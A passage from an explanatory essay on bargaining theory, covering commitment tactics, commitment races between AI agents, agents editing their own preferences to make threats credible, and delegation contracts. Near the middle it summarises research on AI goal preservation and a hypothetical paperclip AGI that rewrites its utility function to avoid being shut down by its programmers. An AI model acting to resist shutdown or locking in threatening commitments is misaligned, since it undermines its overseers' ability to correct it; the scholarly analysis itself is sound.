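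z1 = 100 × (1 + k1)/(2 + k1 + k2).

If both parties face the same penalty for conceding, each gets 50. If party 1 loses 2 for every point it concedes and party 2 loses only 0.5, party 1 gets 100 × 3/4.5, or about 66.7, and party 2 gets 33.3. If party 2 asked for 40 instead, it would end up with 34.4 and lose 2.8 for conceding, leaving it 31.7, so it does better to ask for 33.3. The parties then agree at once and neither incurs a penalty. Party 1 gains 16.7 over the equal split without changing its fallback, as much as it would have gained under the ordinary Nash formula by raising its fallback from 0 to 33.3.

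This advantage disappears if party 2 can arrange to lose just as much by backing down. In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Levenotoğlu and Tarar (2005) found that negotiators gain leverage from public promises to their constituents when breaking those promises would hurt them politically. But two negotiators who would be hurt to a fairly similar degree face a prisoner's dilemma in which both make high public demands. According to Dutta, the parties in their model exchange offers after a clash and lose some of the gains unless both are extremely patient.

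Dutta's own version allows no further bargaining after the parties make incompatible demands. Each party either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves for it. With the costs used above, party 1 can get anything from about 57 to 86 in equilibrium, so the prediction is much less precise than Muthoo's. If both parties' costs are ten times as high, the range narrows to between 77 and 81.

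The upper limit exists because a greedy demand can make the other side more stubborn. If party 1 demands 90, party 2 can answer with 32. To accept the remaining 10, party 2 would have to give up 22 points of its demand and take a penalty of 11. That would leave it with −1, which is worse than no deal, so it will stick to its demand. Party 1 still gains by accepting 68, but it also gives up 22 points, and its penalty of 44 leaves it with 24. It would have done better with a smaller demand that let party 2 back down.

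### When to expect incompatible commitments

When costs are known, the models of Muthoo and Dutta both end in agreement. In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found a much worse outcome in a model where each party can try to bind itself at a small cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen rule out choices that a party would never have reason to make, then repeat this with the choices that remain.

If an attempt to commit to a demand always succeeds, three outcomes remain. In the first, one party commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible. In the second, the roles are reversed. In the third, conflict is highly likely. If an attempt succeeds only with some probability q below 1, a single outcome remains, and the parties end up in conflict with probability q².

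Moderate demands don't last. Suppose party 2 tries to commit to 50 out of 100. Party 1 has no reason to pay for a commitment to 50, because it can get 50 by staying flexible. But against a flexible opponent, party 2 would do better by trying to commit to everything. Party 1 then expects nothing if party 2's attempt succeeds, so it should plan for the attempt to fail, in which case it would also want to have committed to everything.

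Let q be 0.8, and suppose the pie is worth 100 and the parties split it equally if both attempts fail. If both try to commit to demanding the whole pie, both succeed 64 percent of the time and get nothing. Each party is the only one to succeed 16 percent of the time, and neither succeeds 4 percent of the time. A party's average payoff is 16 + 2 = 18, before the cost of trying. If it stopped trying while the other continued, it would get half the pie in the 20 percent of cases where the other failed, an average of 10. So it will keep trying as long as an attempt costs less than 8, even though both would get 50 if neither tried.

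Incompatible commitments are therefore most likely when both sides can make them easily, neither can see the other's in time, and each has some hope that the other's will fail. A small chance of failure gives each party a reason to compete with a rival who would otherwise have won, so it doesn't make them more cautious. Miettinen's survey of this literature, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), treats the possibility of unavoidable waste as its main finding. The problem remains even when commitments wear off. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random times and flexible negotiators can make new ones, which leads to a war of attrition that delays agreement.

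People seem to use commitments less aggressively than this. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other set the lowest offer they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When responders could first bind themselves to a minimum, most asked for about half or a little more, although theory predicted they would ask for 10 euros. When both players could bind themselves, responders' demands clustered even more closely around half. By the late rounds, almost every pair reached agreement in both versions, while a substantial number of pairs bargaining without commitments still failed to agree.

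Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. If they are right, an agent without those concerns might make harsher demands. They also describe a less reassuring 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Responders chose the minimum they would accept and a penalty for accepting less, and proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the minimum credible. But learning the proposer's commitment did not change the responders' own commitments, so the risk of a clash had little effect on them.

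### The race to commit first

Schelling showed that the parties in his imagined society can deadlock if they bargain by letter. A firm offer binds its author as soon as they sign it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, neither can accept what the other demands.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni's plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a version with two AIs. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but the other AI can verify this only after a delay. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either sees that the other has. The demands total 120 percent, so the successors cannot agree.

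DiGiovanni argues that the problem may remain even if each AI promises to retract its demand on finding that the other has made an incompatible one, because an AI that sees such a promise can exploit it by making a high demand. Each AI may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

Suppose two AIs get nothing if both commit unconditionally and 50 each if both promise to retract. If only one promises to retract, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. Compared with promising to retract, committing gains an AI 10 if the other would retract and loses it 40 if the other also commits. It should therefore commit if it thinks the chance that the other commits is below 20 percent. But if an AI that commits could demand 90 and leave the retracting one with 10, committing would gain it 40 or lose it 10, and would be worthwhile at any chance below 80 percent. An AI that wants to promise to retract should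 therefore limit how much it will concede, since an open-ended promise encourages the other AI to demand as much as possible.

Daniel Kokotajlo calls the wider danger the commitment races problem. If the first commitment usually wins, an agent has a reason to commit before its rivals do, perhaps even before it has worked out what they want or what it would be wise to demand. Waiting to learn more can leave the agent worse off, because it may learn that a rival has already committed and that its best response is to give in. But agents that commit in haste are more likely to make incompatible demands. An agent that can modify itself could commit very early, since it wouldn't need a court or other third party to hold it to its demand.

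Schelling thought that recognising the risk of simultaneous commitment could discourage both sides from committing. Whether it does depends on how likely each agent thinks a clash is, and Ellingsen and Miettinen's result suggests that the risk won't deter agents if they lose little by committing and commitments sometimes fail.

A better reply is that a commitment wins only if the other side responds to it. If Bob knows that his early demand cannot influence Alice, he gains nothing by making it early. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that can open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. Alice may close hers until she can commit to a more sophisticated strategy. Schelling had noticed the same advantage in being visibly out of reach, since nobody can deter a party that cannot receive messages. But Bob can close his channel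 too, and then each side is again committing without knowing what the other has committed to. Alice could also leave the channel open and refuse to give in, a policy with its own drawbacks and conditions.

Agents may also be able to commit to a rule for choosing demands before fixing the demands themselves. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can make such partial commitments early and settle the rest after learning more. For example, Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually accept, and otherwise to insisting on at least half. Bob then doesn't automatically win by committing first to 70 percent, because Alice's rule requires her to refuse the remaining 30. Such a rule is harder to exploit than an open-ended promise to retract, but each agent needs a reliable way to inspect the other's rule, and the two rules can still conflict.

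The parties could avoid the race by agreeing on an order. Vidal-Puga (2003), in *Bargaining with commitments*, studies a procedure in which a random draw decides who commits first, and each later party sees the earlier commitments before making its own. In the machine case, a seller drawn first would ask for the full 100, since the buyer has no other use for its money. A buyer drawn first would offer 20, the most the seller could get from the scrap dealer. The seller's average price is 60, the same as under the Nash formula, and the two demands never clash. Fallbacks also matter again, because the party that commits first has to leave the other as much as its fallback is worth. But the procedure works only if neither party can bind itself before the draw.

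## Changing one's own preferences

An agent that can rewrite its own preferences can stop wanting to accept less than it demands, instead of binding itself to the demand. But the agent before the change and the agent after it want different things, so they may disagree about whether the change was worth making.

### Attitude to risk

An agent can gain by changing only its attitude to risk. Suppose two parties divide a pie of size 1 and party 1 gets x. Party 1's utility is x^a, party 2's is (1 − x)^b, and both fallbacks are worth zero. An exponent of 1 makes a party risk neutral. A lower exponent makes it risk averse, because each extra slice adds less utility than the one before. The Nash solution maximises x^a(1 − x)^b, which requires a/x = b/(1 − x). Party 1's share is therefore

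x = a/(a + b).

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, party 1 gets a third of the pie. If it modifies itself so that a is also 1, it gets half, even though the pie and what each party gets without a deal are unchanged.

Suppose the parties are considering an equal split. To get 51 percent instead of 50, a risk-neutral party would accept almost a 2 percent chance of losing the deal. A party with an exponent of 0.5 would accept only about 1 percent, so it gives way. When the risk-neutral party gets two thirds and the other gets one third, each would accept a risk of about 1.5 percent for another percentage point.

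Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied parties that can misreport their utility functions. A real change of preferences has the same effect on the formula as a lie that the other side believes. Since a/(a + b) rises with a for any b, each party does best to appear risk neutral. If both do so, they split the pie equally. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that this outcome favours the more risk-averse party, which has more room to misreport.

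The result depends on a rule that nobody may claim to like risk. Gómez drops the rule, since a party willing to misreport its preferences has no reason to stop at claiming risk neutrality. In his example, the more risk-averse party would get a third of the pie under the true preferences. Without the rule, any division that gives it between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium. A party that can credibly commit first can choose its preferred division in this range. If the two reports leave the Nash solution undefined, a coin toss decides who gets everything. A party whose utility is the square root of its share would value that toss the same as a guaranteed quarter of the pie.

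Burtraw's *Strategic delegation in bargaining* (1992) also found several equilibria after allowing a broader class of utility functions. Burtraw's *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (1993) added imperfect communication between principals and the agents bargaining for them. The agents sometimes fail to agree, but as the noise approaches zero, the model selects one of the many equilibria.

With several goods to divide, a party can also misreport which goods it prefers. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) showed that the parties can still reach an equilibrium that is roughly the division they would get if they had equal budgets and bought the goods at market-clearing prices, given their true preferences. For example, suppose there are ten apples and ten oranges, and one party likes apples twice as much as oranges while the other has the reverse preference. Each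 then gets all ten of its favourite fruit. So misreporting by both sides need not waste anything, though Sobel's result does not rule out worse equilibria.

An agent that changes its attitude to risk, rather than lying about it, also has to use the new attitude in its other decisions. For example, an agent with a square-root utility function would pay at most 25 for an even chance of winning 100, but after becoming risk neutral it would pay up to 50.

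### The value of having no deal

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, points out that Crawford and Varian, Sobel, and Burtraw (1992) all fix the value of failing to reach an agreement at zero. An agent that can edit its preferences could change that value too.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and neither gets anything without a deal. If party 1 changes its preferences so that it values having no deal as much as receiving 40, its share under the Nash bargaining solution rises from 50 to 70. Building an alternative to the deal that could earn 40 would raise its share by the same amount, but changing its preferences still leaves party 1 with nothing if the talks fail.

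If both parties raise their valuations of breakdown to 60, no deal is possible, because they would need 120 between them and have only 100 to divide. Judged by their original preferences, each gets nothing. The edited parties would not see this as a mistake, because each now values breakdown at 60, which is more than half of the 100.

A party gains half a point for each extra point of value it places on breakdown, as long as the two parties' valuations add up to no more than 100. If party 2 values breakdown at 40, party 1 therefore does best to value it at 60, and gets 60. Any pair of valuations that adds up to 100 is stable in this way, including 50 and 50 or 90 and 10. Choosing how much to value breakdown is very similar to choosing a demand, and it carries the same risk of a clash when neither side sees the other's choice in time.

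The losses are less abrupt when the parties don't know each other's values. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) considers a seller and a buyer who each privately value a good at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the paper's main example, both name a price at the same time and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Both shade their prices, so they trade only if the buyer values the good at least 0.25 more than the seller does.

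Suppose the seller becomes attached to the good during the talks and values it at 0.1 more than it otherwise would, while the buyer may come to value it at 0.1 less. Each side knows about the other's bias. The table gives the results in cents, measured by the parties' original values, for a good worth up to a dollar.

| Who is biased | Chance of trade | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
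|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Seller only | 23% | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Both | 18% | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If the seller becomes attached to the good, the seller gains about 5 percent and the buyer loses about 27 percent. The buyer can then raise its payoff from 5.1 to 5.4 by becoming stingy, and biases of 0.1 on each side are an equilibrium. Both would be better off if neither were biased, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

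Making agreement more valuable can increase the bias. If a third party pays the traders for completing a deal, they have more to gain by being tough. In the same example, a subsidy of 33 cents each maximises the parties' total gains after they have paid for it. This subsidy raises both biases from 10 cents to about 17. Without the biases, half that subsidy would be enough.

### A taste for carrying out threats

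An agent can also modify itself so that it wants to carry out its threats. In the earlier example, Bob can make Alice lose 100 only by giving up the 40 he would get by ignoring her, so she has little reason to believe his threat.

Suppose Bob gives himself a taste for punishing people who refuse him, strong enough that harming Alice after a refusal is worth 50 to him. If she refuses, he will now prefer harming her to ignoring her, so his threat is subgame perfect. The taste must be worth more than 40 to him to have this effect.

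The taste also improves Bob's terms because he now minds failure less. The disagreement point is −100 for Alice and 50 for Bob, and they still have 90 to divide if he helps her. The Nash formula gives Bob 120 and Alice −30, compared with 65 and 25 before he had the means to harm her. But if Alice refuses, Bob harms her and earns nothing, and his enjoyment of harming her has no value under his original preferences. The edit raises his expected earnings only if the chance of refusal is below about 46 percent. A stronger taste could prevent a deal. If punishing Alice were worth 200 to Bob, he would prefer it to any payment she would make.

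General spite would also make the threat believable. If Bob counted each point Alice lost as half a point gained, harming her would again be worth 50 to him. But he would also value helping her, before any payment, at 0 instead of 30. A taste that applies only after a refusal interferes less with his other decisions. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel trace the general idea to Schelling and cite the economist Robert Frank's argument that human emotions may be useful as commitment devices. Their 2002 paper, *What to Maximize If You Must*, applies the idea well beyond threats.

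Edits of this kind weaken one proposed defence against extortion, which is to count a fallback only if it is a best response to the other side's fallback. This rule excludes Bob's threat to harm Alice as long as he would rather ignore her. Once he has edited himself, harming her is his best response, so the rule counts the threat. The edit raises his payoff from 65 to 120 under this rule, and from 95 to 120 under the CoCo value, which already counted the threat. Basing the disagreement point on equilibrium play therefore gives Bob a larger reward for changing his preferences before the talks. This is not a strong reason to prefer the CoCo value, which also rewards the edit and gives Bob more than the equilibrium rule does if he doesn't edit himself.

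### Strategically useful preferences

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel study smooth games, in which players choose quantities or efforts from a continuous range and can see one another's preferences. They show that in almost every such game, and for almost every kind of distortion of a player's true payoffs, some amount of distortion raises the player's true payoff.

They argue that a small distortion in a player's preferences has two effects. It moves the player slightly away from its best choice, which barely lowers its payoff because payoffs change little near the best choice. It also changes what the other players do, which can affect the player's payoff much more.

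For example, suppose two firms have no production costs and the market price is 12 minus their total output. Each normally produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose firm 1 acts as if each unit earned it an extra 0.6. If firm 2 kept producing 4 units, firm 1 would produce 4.3 and earn 15.91, a loss of 0.09. But firm 2 sees that firm 1 now wants to produce more, so it cuts its own output to 3.8. Firm 1 then produces 4.4 and earns 16.72.

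With a distortion of 3 per unit, firm 1 produces 6 units and earns 18, while firm 2 produces 3 and earns 9. If the firms compete when they fail to agree on collusion, these profits are their fallbacks in bargaining. Together they could earn 36. Splitting the gain over their competitive profits equally would give each firm 18 without the distortion, but with it firm 1 gets 22.5 and firm 2 gets 13.5. Firm 1 has improved its BATNA in real money by changing what it wants, because its fallback depends on how its rival reacts. The same change would not raise a scrap dealer's fixed offer of 20. If firm 2 also makes the change, each firm earns only 10 when the talks fail.

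Under the general result, toughness helps in some games but not in others. Where a little spite helps a player, a little altruism will usually hurt it, and in other games the reverse is true. The result does not cover a choice between a few separate options, such as Bob's.

Much of this research is about how preferences evolve rather than how agents deliberately edit them. In the models, agents with different preferences meet at random, and those that earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, analyse this as a game in which each player first picks its preferences and then plays according to them, but its true payoffs determine how well it does. An agent considering whether to edit its preferences faces much the same choice, except that it can work out in advance which preferences would earn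 it the most.

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, identify a class of bargaining procedures under which a population settles on moderate toughness. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2005), in *Learning to like what you have*, use a similar model to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. People who value their possessions more highly get better terms in two-person trades, so the tendency survives.

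*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) describes a two-stage demand game in which tough behaviour survives even though it can waste almost all of the surplus. The paper also considers the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. In that game, toughness dies out if the proposer cannot directly observe the responder's commitment to rejecting low offers. An agent that edits its own preferences has the same weakness if nobody can see the edit.

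### Toughness and breakdown

A tough agent may also end up with no deal because it pushed too hard. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, puts this trade-off into a simple model. Each party chooses a level of toughness, x1 or x2. If they agree, party 1's share is x1/(x1 + x2), but the talks break down with probability (x1 + x2)/12. Party 1's expected payoff is therefore

x1/(x1 + x2) − x1/12.

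In equilibrium, both parties choose a toughness of 3. They split the pie equally if the talks succeed, but the talks fail half the time, so each party expects 25 percent of the pie. If both chose a toughness of 1, the talks would fail one time in six and each would expect about 42 percent. But a party that stayed at 3 against an opponent at 1 would expect 50 percent.

The failure rate depends heavily on how the risk of breakdown grows with toughness. Rasmusen gives a version in which the risk rises more suddenly, and the equilibrium failure rate drops to about 17 percent. The shares stay equal in both versions because a party with a larger share would have more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to get tougher.

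Editing one's attitude to risk is less worthwhile in this model than under the Nash formula. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a risk-averse party with a toughness of 2.33 faces a nearly risk-neutral one with a toughness of 2.95. The risk-averse party gets about 44 percent of the pie if they agree, and the talks fail 44 percent of the time. If it edited itself to be as tolerant of risk as its opponent, its share would rise to 50 percent, but so would the chance of failure. Its expected share would rise only from 24.7 percent to 25 percent. By its original preferences, the edit would be a loss, because under the example's utility function the bargain would be equivalent to a guaranteed 20 percent of the pie before the edit and a guaranteed 19 percent after it.

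The Nash formula overstates the benefit of the edit because it assumes that the parties always agree. Rasmusen observes that a "risk-averse" party in Nash's theory faces no risk, and that only the shape of its utility function affects the result. An agent should therefore find out whether its opponent will respond to greater boldness by conceding or by pushing harder.

### Original and edited goals

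An agent can value the same deal very differently before and after its preferences are edited. In the example with two biased traders, Heifetz, Segev and Talley calculate joint gains of 10.8 cents by the traders' original values but 7.2 cents by the values they hold while bargaining. The best subsidy also differs, at 33 cents for each trader by the original values and less than 6 cents by the bargaining values.

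The original agent decides whether to make the edit, so its preferences explain the decision. It should judge the edit by how much of what it now wants it would get afterward. A principal that owns the agent should likewise judge the edit by the principal's own interests, and has no reason to count the satisfaction an edited agent gets from scrapping a machine.

An agent may serve its current goal better by adopting a different one if other agents respond to what it wants. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to preserve their goals unless their designers counteract this. An agent normally expects to achieve less of what it wants if its future self wants something else. But this is a reason to keep a goal only as far as keeping it serves that goal.

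In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have a drive to modify its utility function so that it can bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, or resist blackmail. In one of their examples, an AGI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. It therefore edits itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, expecting this to lead to more paperclips. If it had a 10 percent chance of surviving unedited and making 100 paperclips, it would gain by becoming an agent that was sure to survive and make 50.

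The paperclip maker accepts a permanent change because the alternative is so bad. An agent with an ordinary deal to negotiate has less to gain, and it may lose more later by acting on its new preferences. In the machine case, a seller that came to value scrapping at 70 would raise the Nash price from 60 to 85 with a buyer who valued the machine at 100. Suppose it then had two more machines to sell, to buyers who valued them at only 50. With its old preferences, it would have sold each for 35. With its new ones, it would rather scrap them, and the scrap dealer pays only 20 each. It would lose 30 on the two machines, more than the 25 it gained on the first.

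An agent that changes its preferences for a negotiation may not want to change them back afterward. Suppose party 1 has come to value breakdown at 40, and the other side offers 30. Its original self would want it to restore the old preferences and accept. The edited agent prefers breakdown to an offer of 30, so it has no reason to do either. Goal preservation now applies to the new preferences, which makes the refusal believable and the edit hard to undo.

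An agent could set its edit to expire. In Heifetz, Segev and Talley's model, the biases are temporary, and each side returns to its normal values after the deal. But if the edit expires on a fixed date and the talks can continue past it, the other side can wait until then. Party 1 could safely return to normal once a refusal had ended the talks for good, but Bob could not. He harms Alice only after she refuses, so she can ignore his threat if she knows that his taste for punishment will disappear at that point. His new preferences have to last until he has had the chance to act on them, which is when they do him the most harm.

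The edited agent might also cancel the expiry, because the expiry would remove goals it now holds. Its original self could try to prevent this by making acceptance of the expiry part of the new preferences, or by letting someone else control the expiry. Keeping a separate set of preferences for every negotiation may also take a lot of resources. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that the complexity of adapting to each new interaction may favour agents that consistently pursue a single utility function, including one that gives weight to others' payoffs. An agent that bargains often may therefore do better with a mild disposition it can keep than with a severe one it has to remove after each deal.

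## Appointing an agent to bargain

An agent that edits its own preferences is left with the new ones after the deal. It can avoid this by appointing a delegate that already has useful preferences, or by paying a delegate in a way that produces them. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, trace the idea to Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a rational player may do well to choose irrational agents. A rational delegate can also be useful if it has less to lose than the principal if the talks fail.

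### Rewarding a delegate for failure

*Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (Kirstein, 2009) models a contract that pays the delegate a share s of whatever it secures for the principal, and a bonus b if the talks fail. The principal cannot forbid the delegate from accepting offers below a certain amount, so the delegate decides which offers to take.

Suppose the pie is worth 1, the other side has a fallback of 0, and the delegate secures x for the principal. The delegate earns sx from a deal and b from failure, so it gains sx − b by agreeing. The other side gains 1 − x. The Nash solution maximises (sx − b)(1 − x), which requires s(1 − x) = sx − b. The delegate therefore secures

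x = (s + b)/(2s).

If s is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the delegate secures 0.75. It earns 0.15, and the principal keeps 0.6. A principal with a fallback of 0 would have got 0.5 by bargaining in person.

How the delegate bargains depends on the ratio of the bonus to its share of the deal. On this contract it gets a bonus of 0.1 if bargaining fails and only a fifth of any deal, so it would have to secure 0.5 to earn as much from a deal as from failure. It therefore bargains like someone with a fallback of 0.5.

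A small share doesn't help the principal unless the delegate also gets a bonus. If b is zero, the delegate secures half the pie whatever its share, because the Nash solution does not depend on the units in which a bargainer's gains are measured. Delegation can even deprive the principal of the benefit of its own fallback. In the machine case, suppose the owner hires a delegate who gets 10 percent of the buyer's price and nothing otherwise. The delegate gains nothing from the scrap dealer's offer to pay the owner 20, so it settles for 50, although the owner would have got 60 by bargaining directly. If the owner also pays the delegate 10 percent of any sale to the dealer, the price goes back to 60.

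The contract has to meet three conditions:

- The bonus cannot exceed the share, or the delegate would rather fail than win the whole pie.
- The delegate must earn at least as much as it could elsewhere. If it could earn u, then (s + b)/2 must be at least u.
- The principal must keep at least what it would get by bargaining in person, which is (1 + d)/2 if its own fallback is d.

The principal's payoff rises with the bonus and falls with the share. The principal therefore does best to raise the bonus until it equals the share, where the delegate secures the whole pie, and then to set both as low as the delegate will accept. The optimum is s = b = u. If the delegate could earn 0.1 elsewhere, the principal keeps 0.9, the delegate gets 0.1 and the other side gets nothing. Hiring the delegate is worthwhile only if u is below (1 − d)/2, which is what the other side would get without the delegate.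 With a fallback of 0, the principal would not hire a delegate who could earn more than 0.5 elsewhere.

In the machine case, a delegate who could earn 10 elsewhere would negotiate a price of 100, and the owner would keep 90. If the talks failed, the owner would receive 20 from the dealer but owe the delegate 10. The contract therefore halves the owner's BATNA from 20 to 10, yet it raises the price from 60 to 100. The bargaining advantage comes entirely from the delegate's disagreement payoff.

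Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, adds that the delegate's bargaining skill does not affect the optimal contract. This makes sense, since skill cannot affect the division if the delegate will not take less than the whole pie.

The weakness of the optimal contract is that neither negotiator loses anything if the talks fail. The delegate earns 0.1 and the other side gets nothing, whether or not they reach a deal. Only the principal loses, because it has to pay the bonus without getting a deal. If the talks fail with probability p, the principal expects 0.9 − p, so it would have done better to bargain in person if p is above 40 percent.

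The principal could give the delegate a reason to agree, but would keep less for itself. With a share of 0.11 and a bonus of 0.09, the delegate earns 0.1 from a deal and 0.09 from failure. It then secures about 0.91, and the principal keeps 0.81. Making a deal worth 0.01 more to the delegate than failure reduces the principal's payoff by 0.09, although the other side now also has 0.09 to lose.

Kirstein suggests that the model may help explain why American real-estate agents typically earn a commission of only 6 percent. An agent who raises the price of a house from $420,000 to $430,000 earns an extra $600, which is little reason to risk the sale. Under standard contract theory, a risk-neutral agent would pay the owner a fixed sum and keep the whole price. But the explanation is incomplete, because in the model a low commission gives the seller a bargaining advantage only if the agent also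 receives a bonus when the sale fails, and real-estate agents normally earn nothing if the house doesn't sell.

The result also depends on what the other side fears. If the delegate collects its bonus only by leaving for good, the outside option principle applies. A bonus of 0.1 and a share of 0.2 then give the delegate an effective fallback of 0.5, which doesn't improve the deal because the delegate would secure at least that much anyway. The principal would keep only 0.4 after paying the delegate. A bonus equal to the share would still win the whole pie.

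Kirstein lets only one side appoint a delegate. If both principals offered a share of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.1, each delegate would refuse anything less than the whole pie, the talks would fail, and each principal would lose 0.1. If both offered a share of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.1, each delegate would need at least 0.5 of the pie, so they could agree only on an equal split. Each principal would then keep 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would have had without a delegate.

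### Authority over the fallback

A principal can also choose a delegate for its preferences and pay it a fixed wage. Segendorff studies two nations that do this when they bargain over a public good. Each nation has one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a good that benefits both nations, such as lower carbon emissions. If the nations contribute x1 and x2 to the public good, a citizen of nation 1 has utility

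θ ln(1 − x1) + x1 + x2,

where θ is the strength of that citizen's taste for the private good. Without an agreement, the citizen would want the nation to keep θ for the private good and contribute 1 − θ.

Suppose the principal in each nation has a θ of 0.2. Without bargaining, each nation contributes 0.8 and each principal has a utility of 1.278. Neither takes account of the benefit to the other, so both would be better off if both contributed more. If the principals bargain themselves, rather than through agents, each nation contributes 0.9 and each principal's utility rises to 1.340.

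Now each principal can appoint any of its citizens to negotiate. In what Segendorff calls weak delegation, the delegate only negotiates, and if the talks fail, each nation contributes 0.8 regardless of who negotiated. In strong delegation, the delegate also decides what his nation contributes if the talks fail, so he would contribute the amount he personally prefers.

Suppose nation 1 appoints a delegate with a θ of 0.5, while the principal of nation 2 bargains in person. If the delegate only negotiates, his reluctance to give up the private good lowers nation 1's contribution from 0.9 to 0.83. But nation 2's contribution also falls, to 0.87, so the utility of nation 1's principal rises only slightly, from 1.340 to 1.345.

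If the same delegate also has authority over the fallback, nation 1 will contribute only 0.5 if bargaining breaks down. Nation 2's principal would then have a utility of 0.978, compared with 1.278 if nation 1 contributed 0.8. She therefore accepts an agreement in which her nation contributes 0.92 and nation 1 contributes 0.69. This agreement gives her a utility of 1.099, which is lower than if the nations had never bargained, and raises the utility of nation 1's principal to 1.380.

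The delegate bargains from a strong position because he would be quite content with a contribution of 0.5. He needs no further commitment to carry out the threat, since he would be doing what he prefers. But the principal must be unable to overrule him. Segendorff's example is a president whose decisions the population could reverse only through mass protests, which would be more trouble than the change of policy was worth.

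Nation 2's principal can respond by appointing a similar delegate, which would raise her utility from 1.099 to 1.223. In the equilibrium of Segendorff's example, both principals give authority to delegates with a θ of 0.5. The table shows the outcome under each arrangement, and its last column gives each principal's utility if negotiations break down.

| Arrangement | Delegate's θ | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's utility | Utility after a breakdown |
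|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | None appointed | 0.80 | 1.278 | No talks |
| Principals bargain in person | None appointed | 0.90 | 1.340 | 1.278 |
| Delegates only negotiate | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 | 1.278 |
| Delegates also decide the fallback | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 | 0.861 |

Delegates who only negotiate waste some of the gain from bargaining, but they cannot make either principal worse off than it would be with no bargaining, because each principal can always bargain in person and get at least its breakdown payoff. Strong delegation removes this protection because it changes what happens if bargaining breaks down. The delegates improve on their fallback, but they only bring contributions back up from 0.5 to 0.75.

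The ranking is the same when the principals have different θs. Principals with θs of 0.3 and 0.2 give authority to delegates with θs of 0.69 and 0.58. The principals then get utilities of 1.057 and 1.106, compared with 1.139 and 1.178 without any bargaining.

In a later chapter, Segendorff finds that principals do not avoid this even when they can limit their delegates' authority. Each principal in the model chooses how much authority to give, from none to all, and her best choice is always to give full authority to a delegate who cares less about the public good than she does. If the principals instead fix the amount of authority first, as a constitution might, and appoint delegates only after seeing each other's choice, both still prefer delegates who care less about the public good than they do.

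One principal can gain if the other has little room to respond. Suppose the principals have θs of 0.3 and 0.9, and no citizen has a θ above 1. If the first appoints a delegate at 0.7 and the second appoints one at 1, the first ends up better off than if both had bargained in person, because the second could not appoint anyone much more extreme than itself. Segendorff acknowledges that his results depend partly on his choice of utility function, so they show only that strong delegation can destroy the gains from bargaining.

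Bob can likewise give Alice reason to believe his threat by appointing a delegate who enjoys punishing refusals, but only if the delegate, rather than Bob, decides what to do after she refuses. Delegating lets Bob keep his own preferences in his dealings with everyone else, though he still loses 40 if the delegate carries out the threat.

### Two sides with delegates

*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) studies principals who choose negotiators at the same time, knowing that the negotiators will bargain with each other. A leading case has a single interior equilibrium, in which both principals appoint someone unlike themselves unless their tastes are identical. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. As Segendorff describes the model, the negotiators divide two private goods under the Nash solution, and their payoffs without a deal are fixed at zero.

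As an example of how both can lose, suppose two parties are dividing ten apples and ten oranges. Party 1's utility is a^0.8 × o^0.2, where a and o are the numbers of apples and oranges it gets, and party 2's utility has the exponents swapped. If they bargain in person, each gets eight of its favourite fruit and two of the other, for a utility of about 6.06.

Party 1 could instead appoint a delegate who puts a weight of 0.6 on apples and 0.4 on oranges. This delegate would get 7.5 apples and 3.3 oranges, because he cares more about oranges than party 1 does and gives them up less readily. Party 1's utility would rise to 6.38 and party 2's would fall to 5.48. But party 2 can also appoint a delegate, and in equilibrium both parties choose delegates who put a weight of two thirds on their principal's favourite fruit. Each party then gets 6.7 of its favourite and 3.3 of the other, for a utility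 of only 5.80.

Delegation can never benefit both principals in this setting because, under the Nash solution, any change to the agreement they would reach in person that helps one must hurt the other. The same is true in Segendorff's model when delegation is compared with bargaining in person. Both principals can gain from weak delegation compared with not bargaining at all, but the gain comes from the nations bargaining, not from their delegates being more extreme.

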